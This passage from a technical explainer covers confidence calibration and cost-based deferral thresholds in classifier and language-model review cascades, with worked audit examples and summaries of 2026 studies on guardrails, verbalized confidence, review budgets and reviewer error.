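Deferring items with raw scores above t therefore selects the same items as deferring those with recalibrated scores above g(t). This holds for every threshold, so recalibration doesn't change the available trade-offs between the amount of review and missed defects. It doesn't change AUROC either, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

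For example, suppose every document's true probability of a defect is below 10%, and the classifier reports ten times that probability. An auditor who tunes the threshold on labels will set it at 10% instead of the 1% that an accurate classifier would need, and the same documents will go to review.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves this result for models that state their own confidence. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) studies how to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one. It reports that the share of inputs the cheap model can safely handle depends mainly on ranking quality and much less on calibration.

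Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense put calibration ahead of ranking, and call AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores whether confidence scores match actual accuracy. That criticism is fair when a person has to decide whether to believe a single answer based on its confidence score. But an auditor who can use labeled data to tune a single threshold should care more about ranking.

### Two sources, one threshold

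Calibration matters much more when the threshold is based on prices and the scored items come from different sources. At the earlier prices of $4 for a review and $400 for a missed defect, the threshold is 1%. Suppose a collection has two sources with 20,000 items each. Items from source B score 0.5%, but 3% are defective. Items from source C score 2%, but only 0.2% are defective.

The 1% rule clears all of B, which contains 600 defects, and sends C to review, which costs $80,000 and finds 40. That is $2,000 per defect found, five times the cost of missing one.

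| Items reviewed | Review cost | Defects missed | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C only (the 1% rule) | $80,000 | 600 | $240,000 | $320,000 |
| None | $0 | 640 | $256,000 | $256,000 |
| Both | $160,000 | 0 | $0 | $160,000 |
| B only | $80,000 | 40 | $16,000 | $96,000 |

The rule costs more than reviewing nothing. Tuning the threshold on pooled labels would help, but C scores higher than B, so any threshold that sends B to review also sends C. The best threshold therefore sends everything to review, which costs $160,000. Applying a strictly increasing map to the scores cannot change this because it keeps C above B.

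Using a separate calibration map for each source can correct this. B's map raises its score from 0.5% to 3%, C's map lowers its score from 2% to 0.2%, and the 1% rule then selects only B. A single map that reversed the order would also work here, but only because each source has just one score. If B and C both had items at 0.5% and at 2%, no function of the score alone could separate the sources.

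The usual calibration check would miss the problem. With ten equal-width bins, all 40,000 items fall in the 0–10% bin. Their average score is 1.25% and their actual defect rate is 1.6%, so the ECE is only 0.35 percentage points. The classifier's scores are too low for B and too high for C, and the two errors mostly cancel.

Real systems have similar differences between groups. *Improving Cascade Routing for Structured Attribute Generation with Heterogeneous Confidence* (Mansoori, Scarinci and colleagues, 2026) studies a cascade at Amazon that fills in product details such as weight or colour. A small language model either gives a value or abstains, and a larger model can take over when the small one's confidence is low. On about 408,000 human-labelled examples, the small model's confidence predicted wrong values better for numeric details (AUROC 0.86) than for text (0.72) or details with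 a fixed list of options (0.74).

The same confidence score also meant different things for values and abstentions. Using one threshold for both gave a worse balance of quality and cost than treating them separately. The best version kept every abstention and set a different threshold for values of each type of detail. An auditor could likewise set separate thresholds for a judge's "defective" and "sound" verdicts, or for documents in different languages.

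### What a calibration error can cost

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, prove a limit on the damage from a threshold based on costs. Assume that passing an item on costs the same whatever its score. The rule's extra loss, compared with the best rule that uses the same scores, is then at most the average calibration error:

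extra loss per item ≤ average of |true rate − score|

The loss on the left is in units of one missed defect, so the auditor multiplies the right side by $400.

If the true rate and the score are on the same side of the threshold, the rule makes the right decision and the loss is zero. If they are on opposite sides, the loss is the distance from the true rate to the threshold, which is shorter than the distance from the true rate to the score. Averaging over all items proves the bound.

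In the two-source example, B's true rate is 2 points above the threshold, so clearing an item from B loses $8 on average. C's true rate is 0.8 points below, so reviewing an item from C wastes $3.20 on average. The total loss is $224,000, the difference between the $320,000 and $96,000 in the table. The gaps between score and true rate are larger, at 2.5 and 1.8 points, and give a bound of $344,000. Using the binned ECE of 0.35 points instead would give only $56,000, far below the real loss, because the gaps within a bin cancel. The bound must therefore use the calibration error at each score.

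The bound also doesn't account for information missing from the scores. Suppose the classifier had given every item in both sources a score of 1.6%. Its pooled calibration would be perfect and the bound would be zero, but an auditor following the rule would still review everything for $160,000, while one who knew the sources could spend $96,000.

The bound grows when the next tier makes more mistakes on some items than on others. A more general version of the bound adds the average difference between the next tier's actual loss and the fixed loss the auditor assumed.

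When defects are rare, even a small calibration error can cause a large loss. An average error of 0.1 percentage points would be excellent in most studies, but across a million documents, at $400 per missed defect, it could cause up to $400,000 in extra losses, more than 30 times the cost of the illustrative audit. The actual loss could be much smaller, because errors far from the threshold add no loss.

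### Temperature, Platt and isotonic scaling

The standard methods for fixing poor calibration fit a function that turns raw scores into better probabilities. Two of them work with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the score. *Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds by a single number, the temperature T. For example, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and a temperature of 2 takes the square root of those odds, giving 3 to 1, or 75%. A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 50% and one below 1 pushes them away, but no temperature can move a score across 50%.

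*Platt scaling* multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another:

new log-odds = a × (old log-odds) + b

The added term b can shift every score up or down, as audits often require. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of defective and sound documents, then runs it on a collection where 0.2% of documents are defective. If each kind of document looks the same in both sets, the developer only needs to divide the odds by 499, the collection's ratio of sound to defective documents. A score of 90% becomes about 1.8%, and the 1% threshold corresponds to a raw score of about 83%. Temperature scaling cannot make this correction, because it leaves a score of 50% unchanged when it should become 0.2%.

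*Isotonic regression* fits a step function that never decreases. It can follow a more complicated pattern than the other two methods, but it gives every score on the same step the same probability, so a threshold can't separate those items. If an audit can review 3,000 documents and 20,000 share the step at the cutoff, the auditor should break the tie with the raw scores.

When items are ranked by a single score, all three maps keep their order or create ties, as long as Platt's slope a is positive. With three or more possible verdicts, however, temperature scaling can reorder items ranked by the probability of their top verdict. Suppose a judge gives the three verdicts probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1% on one answer, and 48%, 26% and 26% on another. The first answer ranks higher, but scaling with a temperature of one half changes the top probabilities to 51% and 63%, which puts the second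 answer ahead.

These repairs usually work well on data like the sample used to fit them. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* tested 18 guardrails, models that check text for harmful content, on ten benchmarks. Their ECE was between 6% and 28% before recalibration, which brought it below 2.5% in most cases. A cascade from a calibrated guardrail with 2 billion parameters to one with 8 billion came within a percentage point of the larger model's accuracy and cost 55% less. If cost is proportional to size, the smaller guardrail sent about 20% of the inputs to the larger one.

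That saving is not due to calibration alone. By the proof above, an auditor tuning a threshold on one guardrail's raw scores could get the same trade-offs between cost and accuracy as with Platt scaling. Recalibration makes it easier to choose a threshold without starting from scratch for each guardrail.

Zhang and colleagues fit one temperature per model, so that a confidence score of 80% means about the same thing whichever model produces it, and then use one threshold throughout the cascade. In tests with 8-billion- and 26-billion-parameter models, their method avoided about 47% of calls to the larger model and averaged 70.4% accuracy on six sets of multiple-choice questions, compared with 69.1% for the larger model alone. Part of that gain came from combining the two models' answers on deferred questions. Estimated computation, based on model size, fell by only about 16% because the small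 model still had to answer every question.

### Eleven models that state their confidence

Many commercial models do not reveal the probabilities behind their answers, so auditors often ask a judge to state its confidence as a number. Shen tested this with eleven small open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. For each of the 22 model and question-set pairs, Shen used 200 questions to fit the repairs and the rest to test them (1,271 for ARC-Challenge and 617 for TruthfulQA).

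The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every pair, although accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because they were more accurate, which brought their accuracy closer to their stated confidence, while the confidence itself hardly changed.

Temperature scaling cannot correct this pattern. If a model's confidence is always above 50% and its accuracy is below 50%, no temperature can close the gap, and the ECE stays above 50% minus the accuracy. For eight of the 22 pairs, the best temperature was at the limit of the range that Shen searched. Shen reports that all eight came within one percentage point of the predicted minimum. Based on the published accuracies, five did and the other three were 1.5 to 3 points above it, but all eight show the same limitation.

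Platt scaling did much better. For the smallest Gemma model on the science questions, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. But the model did not become more useful. Its accuracy of 25.5% and AUROC of 0.516 were both close to chance. Platt scaling mostly replaced very high confidence on every answer with low confidence.

Isotonic regression gave similar calibration errors, but it merged 20.2 different confidence levels into 5.3 on average, while Platt scaling kept every level. In the worst cases isotonic regression left only one level, so the auditor could only keep all of the model's answers or none.

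Shen then looked for thresholds that would keep the error rate on automatic answers below 20%, using the Clopper–Pearson bound with a correction for trying several thresholds. Only three of the 22 pairs passed:

| Model and questions | Answered automatically | Error rate on the test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, misconceptions | 43.6% | 14.2% |

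With a 10% limit, none passed, partly because there were few labels. Gemma3-12B got 89.2% of the science questions right, so keeping all of its answers would have meant an error rate of 10.8%, well under the 20% limit. It still failed at that limit, probably because 200 labels left too much uncertainty. An auditor whose judge fails such a test should consider buying more labels before replacing the judge.

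Thresholds also transferred poorly between the two kinds of question. When Shen applied five models' thresholds from the science questions to the misconceptions, all five models exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 points. Fitting a separate temperature for each set of questions reduced Gemma3-12B's excess from 12.6 points to 0.9, but the model then answered only 35% of the questions instead of 99%. Llama3.1-8B stayed about 30 points over the limit because its confidence was almost unrelated to whether it was right.

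The repairs also had to be specific to each model. Across the 14 pairs of model and question set where temperature scaling could work, using one temperature for all pairs gave an average ECE of 0.157, and using one per question set gave 0.155. Fitting a separate temperature for each pair reduced it to 0.072. An auditor who replaces the judge should therefore refit the calibration map, even if the documents stay the same.

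### When the scores carry too little information

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) tested cascades on 2,100 decisions about whether students had shown they understood a maths concept. Three experts judged each case, and the majority verdict counted as correct. A small model gave a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, and low-confidence cases went to a larger model from the same company. For each pair of models, Burleigh chose the cheapest threshold that kept the cascade's kappa, a measure of agreement with the experts beyond chance, within 0.02 of the large model's.

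| Small model and large model | AUROC of confidence | Distinct confidence values | Cases passed on | Kappa, cascade | Kappa, large model alone | Cost saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 0.857 | 13 | 7% | 0.802 | 0.819 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.4 | 0.757 | 36 | 47% | 0.763 | 0.770 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Pro | 0.678 | 3 | 13% | 0.783 | 0.810 | 81% |

No threshold met the target for the Gemini pair, so Burleigh used the one with the highest kappa. Flash-Lite gave only three different confidence values, nearly all close to 100%. Even the strictest threshold tested sent only 13% of the cases to the large model, and confidence barely varied among the remaining 87%, so a threshold could hardly separate them. The cascade's kappa was 0.026 lower than the large model's (95% interval 0.010 to 0.042), so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

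For the Claude pair, the estimated loss was 0.017, with an interval from a small gain to a loss of 0.039. This interval overlaps heavily with the Gemini interval, so the study does not establish that the Gemini cascade lost more. Flash-Lite had both weak ranking and too few distinct values, so the study also does not establish which of the two caused its problem.

Burleigh blames GPT-5.4-nano's underconfidence for the 47% of cases passed on, because its average confidence was about 6 points lower than its accuracy. But Burleigh tuned the threshold on labels, which adjusts for confidence that is too low throughout. The GPT cascade more likely had to pass on more cases to reach the target because Nano's kappa was 0.093 below the large model's, compared with 0.036 for Haiku, and its confidence ranked cases less well than Haiku's. If an auditor had applied a fixed threshold, such as 90%, to all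 three models, Nano's underconfidence would have caused unnecessary deferrals.

Asking a model to reason before its verdict can also leave too few usable scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guardrail that reasons first with one that gives only a label. The label-only guardrail had an ECE of 4.3%, which scaling by a single temperature reduced to 1.5%. In the reasoning guardrail, 99.8% of scores were at zero or one, and when it was allowed to flag only 1% of harmless inputs, it kept about a tenth of its recall. A strictly increasing map, such as temperature scaling, cannot separate tied scores.

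Better training can improve a cascade in ways that remapping its confidence scores cannot. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that, before reinforcement learning, trains a model to state its confidence more accurately. The model passes a question to a stronger one when its confidence is below a threshold, which is set to limit how much accuracy the cascade loses. With a limit of 2%, the extra training reduced the share of questions passed on by an average of 27.7 percentage points across several reinforcement learning methods. For one of them, the share fell from 82.9% to 33.3%. A strictly increasing map preserves the ranking of questions by confidence, so it could not have reduced the share when the threshold was tuned on labels. The training therefore probably improved the ranking as well as the calibration.

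### Shifted data and wrong workload forecasts

An auditor can count the items above a score threshold without labels, but needs accurate probabilities to predict the workload in later tiers. Suppose the 50,000 documents that the classifier flags in the illustrative audit have an average score of 10%, although only 3.6% are defective. The judge forwards 95% of defective documents and 2.7% of sound ones, so the auditor will expect about 6,000 human reviews and set aside $24,000, twice what the audit needs. If the scores were too low instead, reviewers would run out of time before they finished.

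Forecasts are even less reliable when the audit moves to a new kind of item. *UniGuard* (2026) tests a small guardrail on agent transcripts and on policies unlike those in its training data. One version had an extra training objective that penalised miscalibration, especially overconfidence. Across three benchmarks, the two versions differed by at most about two points in F1, a score that combines precision and recall. But the version with the objective decided 73–78% of the cases automatically, while the version without it decided only 34–42% and would therefore send about two and a half times as many cases to reviewers.

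The comparison slightly overstates the calibrated guardrail's advantage, because the other version had a higher F1 on the few cases it kept. Still, an auditor who had planned for reviewers to see a quarter of the transcripts would have had far too few reviewers. Temperature scaling only partly fixed calibration on the new formats, leaving an average ECE of 18.5%, compared with 7.9% for the calibrated training and about 30% for no calibration.

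Simple first tiers can be fragile too. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that a classifier based on word counts had an expected calibration error of 13.11% and that its accuracy fell to 53.29% on SafetyBench-ZH, a set of questions unlike its training data.

Shifted data can cause more errors while sending less work to the next tier. Mitra and colleagues kept the threshold of their two-model image cascade at 70% confidence while they gradually degraded the pictures. On a ten-class dataset, accuracy dropped from 92% to 80–85%, but the small model also passed fewer pictures to the large one, with the share falling from about 51% to 34–39%. The small model made more mistakes, yet its predictions changed less from one picture to the next, which could look like an improvement to someone without labels. In an audit, a sudden fall in the deferral rate may mean that the new documents are cleaner, or that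 the classifier no longer recognises the defects.

The same study also tested pictures with a single fixed level of damage. On the ten-class dataset with added noise, a measure of deferral quality, on which 0 is random and 1 is ideal, fell from 0.686 to 0.35. Mitra and colleagues estimate that the cascade therefore missed about 19 percentage points of accuracy that the large model could have recovered. That estimate deserves some caution, because a cascade that defers better than random should not do worse than both of its models. With the mildest noise, they report an accuracy of 58% or less for the cascade, compared with 67% for the small model and 84% for the large one.

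With 100 classes and severe noise, both models fell below 10% accuracy. Better calibration would not have helped, because the large model's answers were too inaccurate to be useful.

### Repairs and the labels they need

| Problem | Repair | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scores too high or too low throughout one source | Platt scaling, or a threshold tuned on labels | One random sample from that source |
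| Scores pooled across sources, models or types of verdict | A separate map or threshold for each group | One random sample per group |
| Same kinds of items, but a new prevalence | Add the same amount to every item's log-odds | Enough random labels to estimate the new prevalence |
| New kinds of items | Refit the map | A fresh random sample of the new items |
| Weak ranking or too many ties | Retrain or replace the first tier | Training data, then a new sample to set the threshold |

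The 200 labels in Shen's study were enough to fit Platt scaling because wrong answers were common. At a prevalence of 0.2%, 200 random documents would probably contain no defects. The auditor can use fewer labels by concentrating on items near the threshold. If 1,000 documents with scores around 1% contain 30 defects instead of the expected ten, the threshold is too high for that group.

In the two-source example, labelling 500 random items from each source would cost $4,000. The auditor would expect to find about 15 defects from B and one from C. At 95% confidence, those counts would put B's rate above 1.8% and C's below 1%, which is just enough to place each source on the correct side of the threshold. The potential saving is $224,000. Labelling 500 items from each of 100 small sources would cost $200,000, so sources that produce similar documents should share a map. Mansoori and colleagues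 took a similar precaution when they set their thresholds from a few simple rules, because fitting many thresholds separately could have overfitted the validation data.

The sample used for recalibration has to include items that the cascade would clear. In a one-sided cascade, the reviewers' verdicts cover only the items that the earlier tiers deferred, so they can't be the only labels. In the example, reviewers would see all of C and none of B. The auditor would soon learn that C's scores are too high, lower them, and stop reviewing C, but B's 600 defects would stay in the collection.

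Calibration maps, like thresholds, need to be tested on labels that were not used to set them. Zhang and colleagues fitted temperatures on one set, chose thresholds on a second for the version of their method that works within a budget, and kept a third for evaluation. Fitting took seconds, so labelling will be the main expense for most audits.

### Confident errors

Some defects score as low as the safest items in the collection. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 banned documents in the illustrative audit contain encoded text that the classifier treats as ordinary computer code, and all 50 are among the 500,000 documents with the lowest scores. Perfect calibration would give those 500,000 documents an average score of 0.01%. At the prices above, clearing all 500,000 would still be the right decision, because reviewing them by hand to find the 50 would cost $2 million, or $40,000 per banned document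 found.

Mansoori and colleagues found many errors of this kind among their small model's abstentions. About 75% of the correct abstentions fell in the highest confidence band, but so did 47% of the wrong ones. A threshold strict enough to catch those errors would also have sent most of the correct abstentions to the larger model.

Platt scaling, a separate calibration map for each source or a retuned threshold can change how many items reach review, but none of them can distinguish a confident error from a sound item with the same score and source. Distinguishing them requires new information, such as the output of a filter that decodes the text before classifying it. A second classifier given the same text may not help if it makes the same mistake. The auditor has to label some of the items that look safest to discover that such errors exist.

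## Dividing a fixed review budget among items and reviewers

An auditor who has well-calibrated scores but can review only k items still has to decide which to review first. Three rules are common. The first is to start with the items most likely to be defective. The second is to start with the items the classifier is least sure about, those whose probability of being defective is closest to 50%. The third is the earlier rule of starting with the largest expected savings, now measured per dollar of review.

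Suppose a two-sided audit has $4,000 to spend on perfect reviewers. As before, a missed defect costs $400 and a wrongful removal costs $20. A full-length document costs $4 to review and a short one costs $2. Documents that nobody reviews get the cheaper automatic action. Each row shows the result of spending the whole budget on one kind of document.

| Documents reviewed | Number | Defects among them | Automatic verdicts corrected | Loss avoided |
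|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% likely to be defective | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | $1,000 |
| 50% likely | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | $10,000 |
| 4% likely | 1,000 | 40 | 40 | $16,000 |
| 3% likely, short | 2,000 | 60 | 60 | $24,000 |

Ranking by probability confirms the most defects. This is useful when an auditor needs verified examples, for instance to train a better classifier, but here the auditor would spend $4,000 to avoid $1,000 of loss, because the audit would have removed those documents anyway. Ranking by uncertainty corrects the most verdicts, which is the right goal when both kinds of error cost the same. Ranking by saving per dollar avoids the most loss.

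The rules often produce the same queue. In a one-sided audit, leaving a document unread costs $400 × p on average, so the probability and saving queues are identical if all reviews cost the same. In a two-sided audit with equal error costs and equal review costs, the uncertainty and saving queues are identical. In both cases, all three queues are identical if no item has a probability above 50%.

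They differ at the last tier of the illustrative audit, which is one-sided. About 57% of the documents that reach the reviewers are defective, so many of them probably have a p well above 50%. An uncertainty queue would leave the most likely defects until last, and the audit would clear any that were still unreviewed when the budget ran out.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* proves that reviewing items in order of true expected saving gives diminishing returns, and that a larger budget adds items without dropping any. Reviewers can therefore start work before the final budget is known. When the savings are only estimated, the best queue can depend on the budget. Among the risk estimates compared on a river-temperature task, one trained on the raw measurements did best when reviewers saw 5–10% of cases, Chow's rule did best at 15–20%, and selective classification,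 which keeps only the most confident verdicts, did best at 30–50%. An auditor should therefore compare queues at the audit's own budget.

Systems with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

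### Moving money between tiers

The auditor can also spend money on catching more defects at an earlier stage. Suppose 1,000 more human reviews would find 100 more defects and cost $4,000. Loosening the classifier's threshold would find 70 more and cost $2,500, including the extra judge calls and human reviews that follow. Human review would find 25 defects per $1,000 and the looser threshold 28, so the auditor should loosen the threshold first.

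Each further step of the same kind usually finds fewer defects:

| Next step | Cost | Extra defects found | Defects per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosen the classifier | $2,500 | 70 | 28 |
| Add 1,000 reviews | $4,000 | 100 | 25 |
| Loosen the classifier again | $2,500 | 50 | 20 |
| Add another 1,000 reviews | $4,000 | 72 | 18 |

With $9,000, the auditor should take the first three steps, which would find 220 more defects. Spending it all on reviews would find at most 190. As when splitting missed defects between tiers, the last dollar spent at each tier should find about the same number of defects. The auditor should measure the yields again after each step, because a looser classifier changes which items reach the judge and the reviewers.

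The average yield is a poor guide to how many more defects reviewers would find with another $1,000. The illustrative audit found 136 defects per $1,000 overall, but that figure includes all the easy ones. The yields of individual steps also show when a budget is too small. If each missed defect costs $400, even the last step in the table would avoid $7,200 of loss for every $1,000 spent.

### Choosing a cascade under a spending cap

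Sun, Zeighami and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Data Processing with Holistic Data Understanding*, describe a system called HoldUp that sorts text records into classes within a spending cap. Its expensive method compares records with each other in batches, because a label such as "urgent" can mean different things in different collections. Its cheap method asks a language model about one record at a time. HoldUp plans its spending in four steps:

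1. It runs the expensive method on one sample batch and records the cost.
2. If every batch would fit under the cap at that cost, it uses the expensive method for everything.
3. Otherwise, it chooses a model for the cheap method. It picks the stronger of two models if that model could label all the remaining records within the cap, and the weaker one if not.
4. It runs the chosen model on all the remaining records, then spends the rest of the money on the expensive method, starting with the least confident answers.

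Suppose there are 10,000 records, the cap is $100, and the expensive method costs $4 per batch of 200 records. Using it for all 50 batches would cost $200, twice the cap. If it labels one batch and the stronger model can label the other 9,800 records for $30, $66 is left. That pays for 16 more batches, so HoldUp sends the 3,200 records with the lowest confidence to the expensive method.

HoldUp does not compare yields when it chooses the model. If the weaker model cost only $3 in this example, the auditor could afford 23 more batches instead of 16, and that plan might be more accurate. Sun and colleagues call their choice a simple heuristic that gave good results. An auditor with a labelled sample could test both plans.

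The cap also relies on a cost estimate from one sample batch. The expensive method needs more rounds of comparison when records are hard to separate, so batches of low-confidence records may cost more than the sample batch. Holding back part of the budget would be prudent.

Without a budget cap, HoldUp averaged 80% accuracy on ten classification datasets, compared with 66% for GPT-4.1 labelling one record at a time. With a cap, the benefit depended on the task. On two collections of scientific paper titles, HoldUp was cheaper and more accurate than labelling every record with GPT-4.1. On news stories, it matched BARGAIN, the threshold method described earlier, at low budgets and outperformed it only at larger ones. On tasks that required a numerical score, the expensive method took so many rounds that, at low budgets, HoldUp used the cheap method for most records and did about as well as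 the cheap method alone.

### Minimum quotas per source

A single queue can leave a whole source unread. In the earlier two-source example, reviewers saw nothing from source B, although 3% of its documents were defective. A minimum quota prevents this by reserving some reviews for every source.

Suppose an audit has 20 sources and reserves 50 reviews for each, at a total cost of $4,000. At the yield above, spending the same money elsewhere would have found 100 defects. But a random sample of 50 documents from source B would have a 78% chance of including at least one defect, which could lead the auditor to the rest of B's 600 defects.

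Reviewing only a small quota of documents from each source will reveal only large problems. If reviewers check 50 documents from a source and find no defects, its defect rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. Reviewing the highest-scoring documents will find more defects if the scores rank that source's documents well, but estimating the source's defect rate still requires a random sample.

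Once a source has had its minimum number of reviews, its quota should also end, and its remaining items should compete with everything else. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* includes experiments in which every policy had to review exactly 10%, 30% or 50% of cases, even when a review was expected to cost more than it saved. With accurate estimates, a policy allowed to stop early could never do worse than one forced to review a fixed share.

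### Testing a new queue before adopting it

An auditor may suspect that the whole queue is in the wrong order. In *PAIRAUDIT*, Tao and Jiang (2026) present a way to test a rival queue using reviews that count towards the budget. They work with intrusion detectors, which label network activity as an attack or harmless. Reviewers can check a tenth of the items and normally start with the detector's least confident labels, so they miss attacks that the detector labels harmless with high confidence. The rival queue ranks items higher if their labels look unusual given their own features and the labels of their neighbours in the network.

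With a budget of 1,000 reviews, PairAudit proposes replacing 333 items in the original queue with 333 from outside it. It matches each newcomer with an item it would replace, and reviewers label 25 random pairs. A pair favours the new queue if the detector was wrong only about the newcomer, and the old queue if the detector was wrong only about the item already there. The method then estimates the probability that the rest of the swap would correct more errors than it loses:

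- If the probability is at least 95% and at least three pairs favoured one side or the other, it adopts the swap.
- If the probability is below 5%, it keeps the original items.
- Otherwise, it buys more pairs. If half the budget has gone without a clear answer, it keeps the original items.

If the first 25 pairs decide which side wins, the test has used 50 reviews, because reviewers read both members of each pair. Reviewers then read the other 308 items from the winning side and 642 of the 667 items that were never in question. The remaining 25 go unread because the test used 25 reviews on items from the losing side.

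The table shows the average number of errors corrected on four network datasets. It also includes Trust Score, a fixed ranking based on how close each item is to known examples of its predicted class.

| Data | Original queue | PairAudit | Trust Score | Budget PairAudit used before deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW | 225 | 328 | 201 | 5.7% |
| CICIDS | 1,098 | 1,887 | 1,984 | 5.0% |
| X-IIoTID | 440 | 781 | 399 | 5.1% |
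| TON | 383 | 463 | 550 | 6.9% |

PairAudit outperformed the original queue on all four datasets. Trust Score outperformed PairAudit on two of them but did worse than the original queue on the other two, so switching to it without testing it first would have been risky.

These four datasets provide little evidence on whether PairAudit can recognise a bad queue, because it adopted the swap in all 21,600 runs. A separate dataset, Coauthor Physics, provides more. PairAudit rejected the swap there in every run after 66 labels. It corrected 1,097 errors on average, which is 23 fewer than the original queue would have corrected without the test (1,120) and 234 more than adopting the swap without the test would have (863).

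Tao and Jiang chose their tasks retrospectively, and they assume that every review costs the same and that reviewers make no mistakes. Audits for rare defects would need more pairs. If 6% of the new items and 4% of the original items were misclassified, 25 pairs would produce only about two decisive results on average.

### When reviewers make mistakes

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of defects and never condemns a sound document. A $4 review now avoids an expected loss of 0.8 × $400 × p, so it is worthwhile only when p is above 1.25%, up from 1% with a perfect reviewer. Writing a for the share of defects the reviewer catches, the rule is

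review when p > c/(a × M)

If the reviewer also condemns 5% of sound documents, at $20 each, the threshold rises to about 1.6%.

In a two-sided cascade, the upper threshold changes far more, falling from 80% for a perfect reviewer to 16%. Reviewing a document now costs $4 plus $80 × p for the defects the reviewer misses, while removing it unread costs $20 × (1 − p), so review is cheaper only when p is below 16%. Above that, the reviewer would save some sound documents but let through too many defective ones.

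In the illustrative audit, these reviewers would confirm 1,368 defects instead of 1,710, and the audit's recall would fall from 85.5% to 68.4%. They would also clear 1,632 documents, 342 of them defective. A second review of those documents would cost about $6,500. If the second reviewer caught 80% of the remaining defects, the review would confirm 42 defects per $1,000. Loosening the classifier would confirm only about 22 per $1,000 with these reviewers, instead of 28. The second reviewer may catch fewer than 80%, because defects that one reviewer misses are probably harder than average to catch. The second review is the better use of money only if it catches more than about 43% of them.

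Better reviewers can also be a poor use of a fixed budget. Suppose an expert charges $10 per document and catches 95% of defects, while an ordinary reviewer charges $4 and catches 80%. If each missed defect costs $400, the expert is worth the extra $6 for any document whose probability of a defect, p, is above 10%. But if another $1,000 of ordinary reviews would find 20 more defects, $6 spent that way would find 0.12 on average. Using the expert on a document finds an extra 0.15 × p defects on average, so with a fixed budget only documents with a p above 80% should go to the expert.

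*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food-assistance payments, suggests that reviewers' errors can matter as much as the classifier's. When reviewers read only cases flagged by AI, 17 jurisdictions reached the target whether the AI's detection rate fell from 80% to 60% or the share of flagged errors that reviewers corrected fell by the same amount. The product rule for recall would predict this.

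### The environmental deferral study

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* tests the general method on real data with simulated reviewers. Its classifier uses weather and river-flow measurements to predict whether the Columbia River is above 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. It is right on 92.7% of test days. A second model estimates the risk that each prediction is wrong and sends the day to an expert when the expected saving exceeds the cost of a review. A false alarm costs as much as 3 reviews, and in the main scenario a missed warm day costs as much as 100.

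When a missed day cost 5, the method cost 0.275 per day even with a perfect reviewer, compared with 0.268 for the classifier alone. The difference is small and comes from one task. But a rule that buys only worthwhile reviews should never cost more on average than the classifier alone, so the result suggests errors in the estimated risks. The method cost 19.2% less than the classifier alone when a missed day cost 10, and 78.4% less when it cost 100.

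Most of that last saving did not require a reviewer. The classifier alone cost about 2.6 per day because it used a 50% threshold. Changing the threshold to suit the prices reduced the cost to 0.596 with no reviews, while the risk model and a perfect reviewer reduced it to 0.567. Chow's rule reduced it further, to 0.416, and reviewed fewer days. An auditor should compare any review scheme with the best automatic one, to avoid crediting reviewers with savings that a better threshold would achieve without them.

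Review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the classifier on the items sent to review. The deferral policy assumed a perfect reviewer. With a simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time, deferral lowered accuracy from 0.927 without review to 0.913. Because missed days carried a heavy penalty, the policy sent 44% of days to review, including many with a low risk of error, and the classifier was already right on 93% of the days sent. A 95%-accurate reviewer raised accuracy to 0.936.

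Accuracy can fall without raising the cost, because accuracy treats misses and false alarms alike. But with a 70%-accurate reviewer, even a policy that allowed for the reviewer's errors had a cost of 1.563 per day, compared with 0.596 for automatic verdicts with a better threshold. The simulated reviewers also made random mistakes, whereas people's mistakes follow patterns.

### Rare defects are easier to miss

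People miss more defects when defects are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of them on average.

A majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate. If three independent reviewers each catch 40% of defects, a majority vote will catch only 35%. Removing a document when any one of the three flags it would catch 78%, but would also produce more false alarms.

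A cascade partly avoids this problem, because more than half of the documents that reach reviewers in the illustrative audit are defective. The risk is greater in random checks of cleared documents, where only about one in 3,400 is defective. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that more accurate AI can cost more to check because its remaining errors are rarer. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI improves.

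Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and users received feedback on those. Of the rest, 20% showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the feedback images also showed them, individual users missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells. Raising that share to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms.

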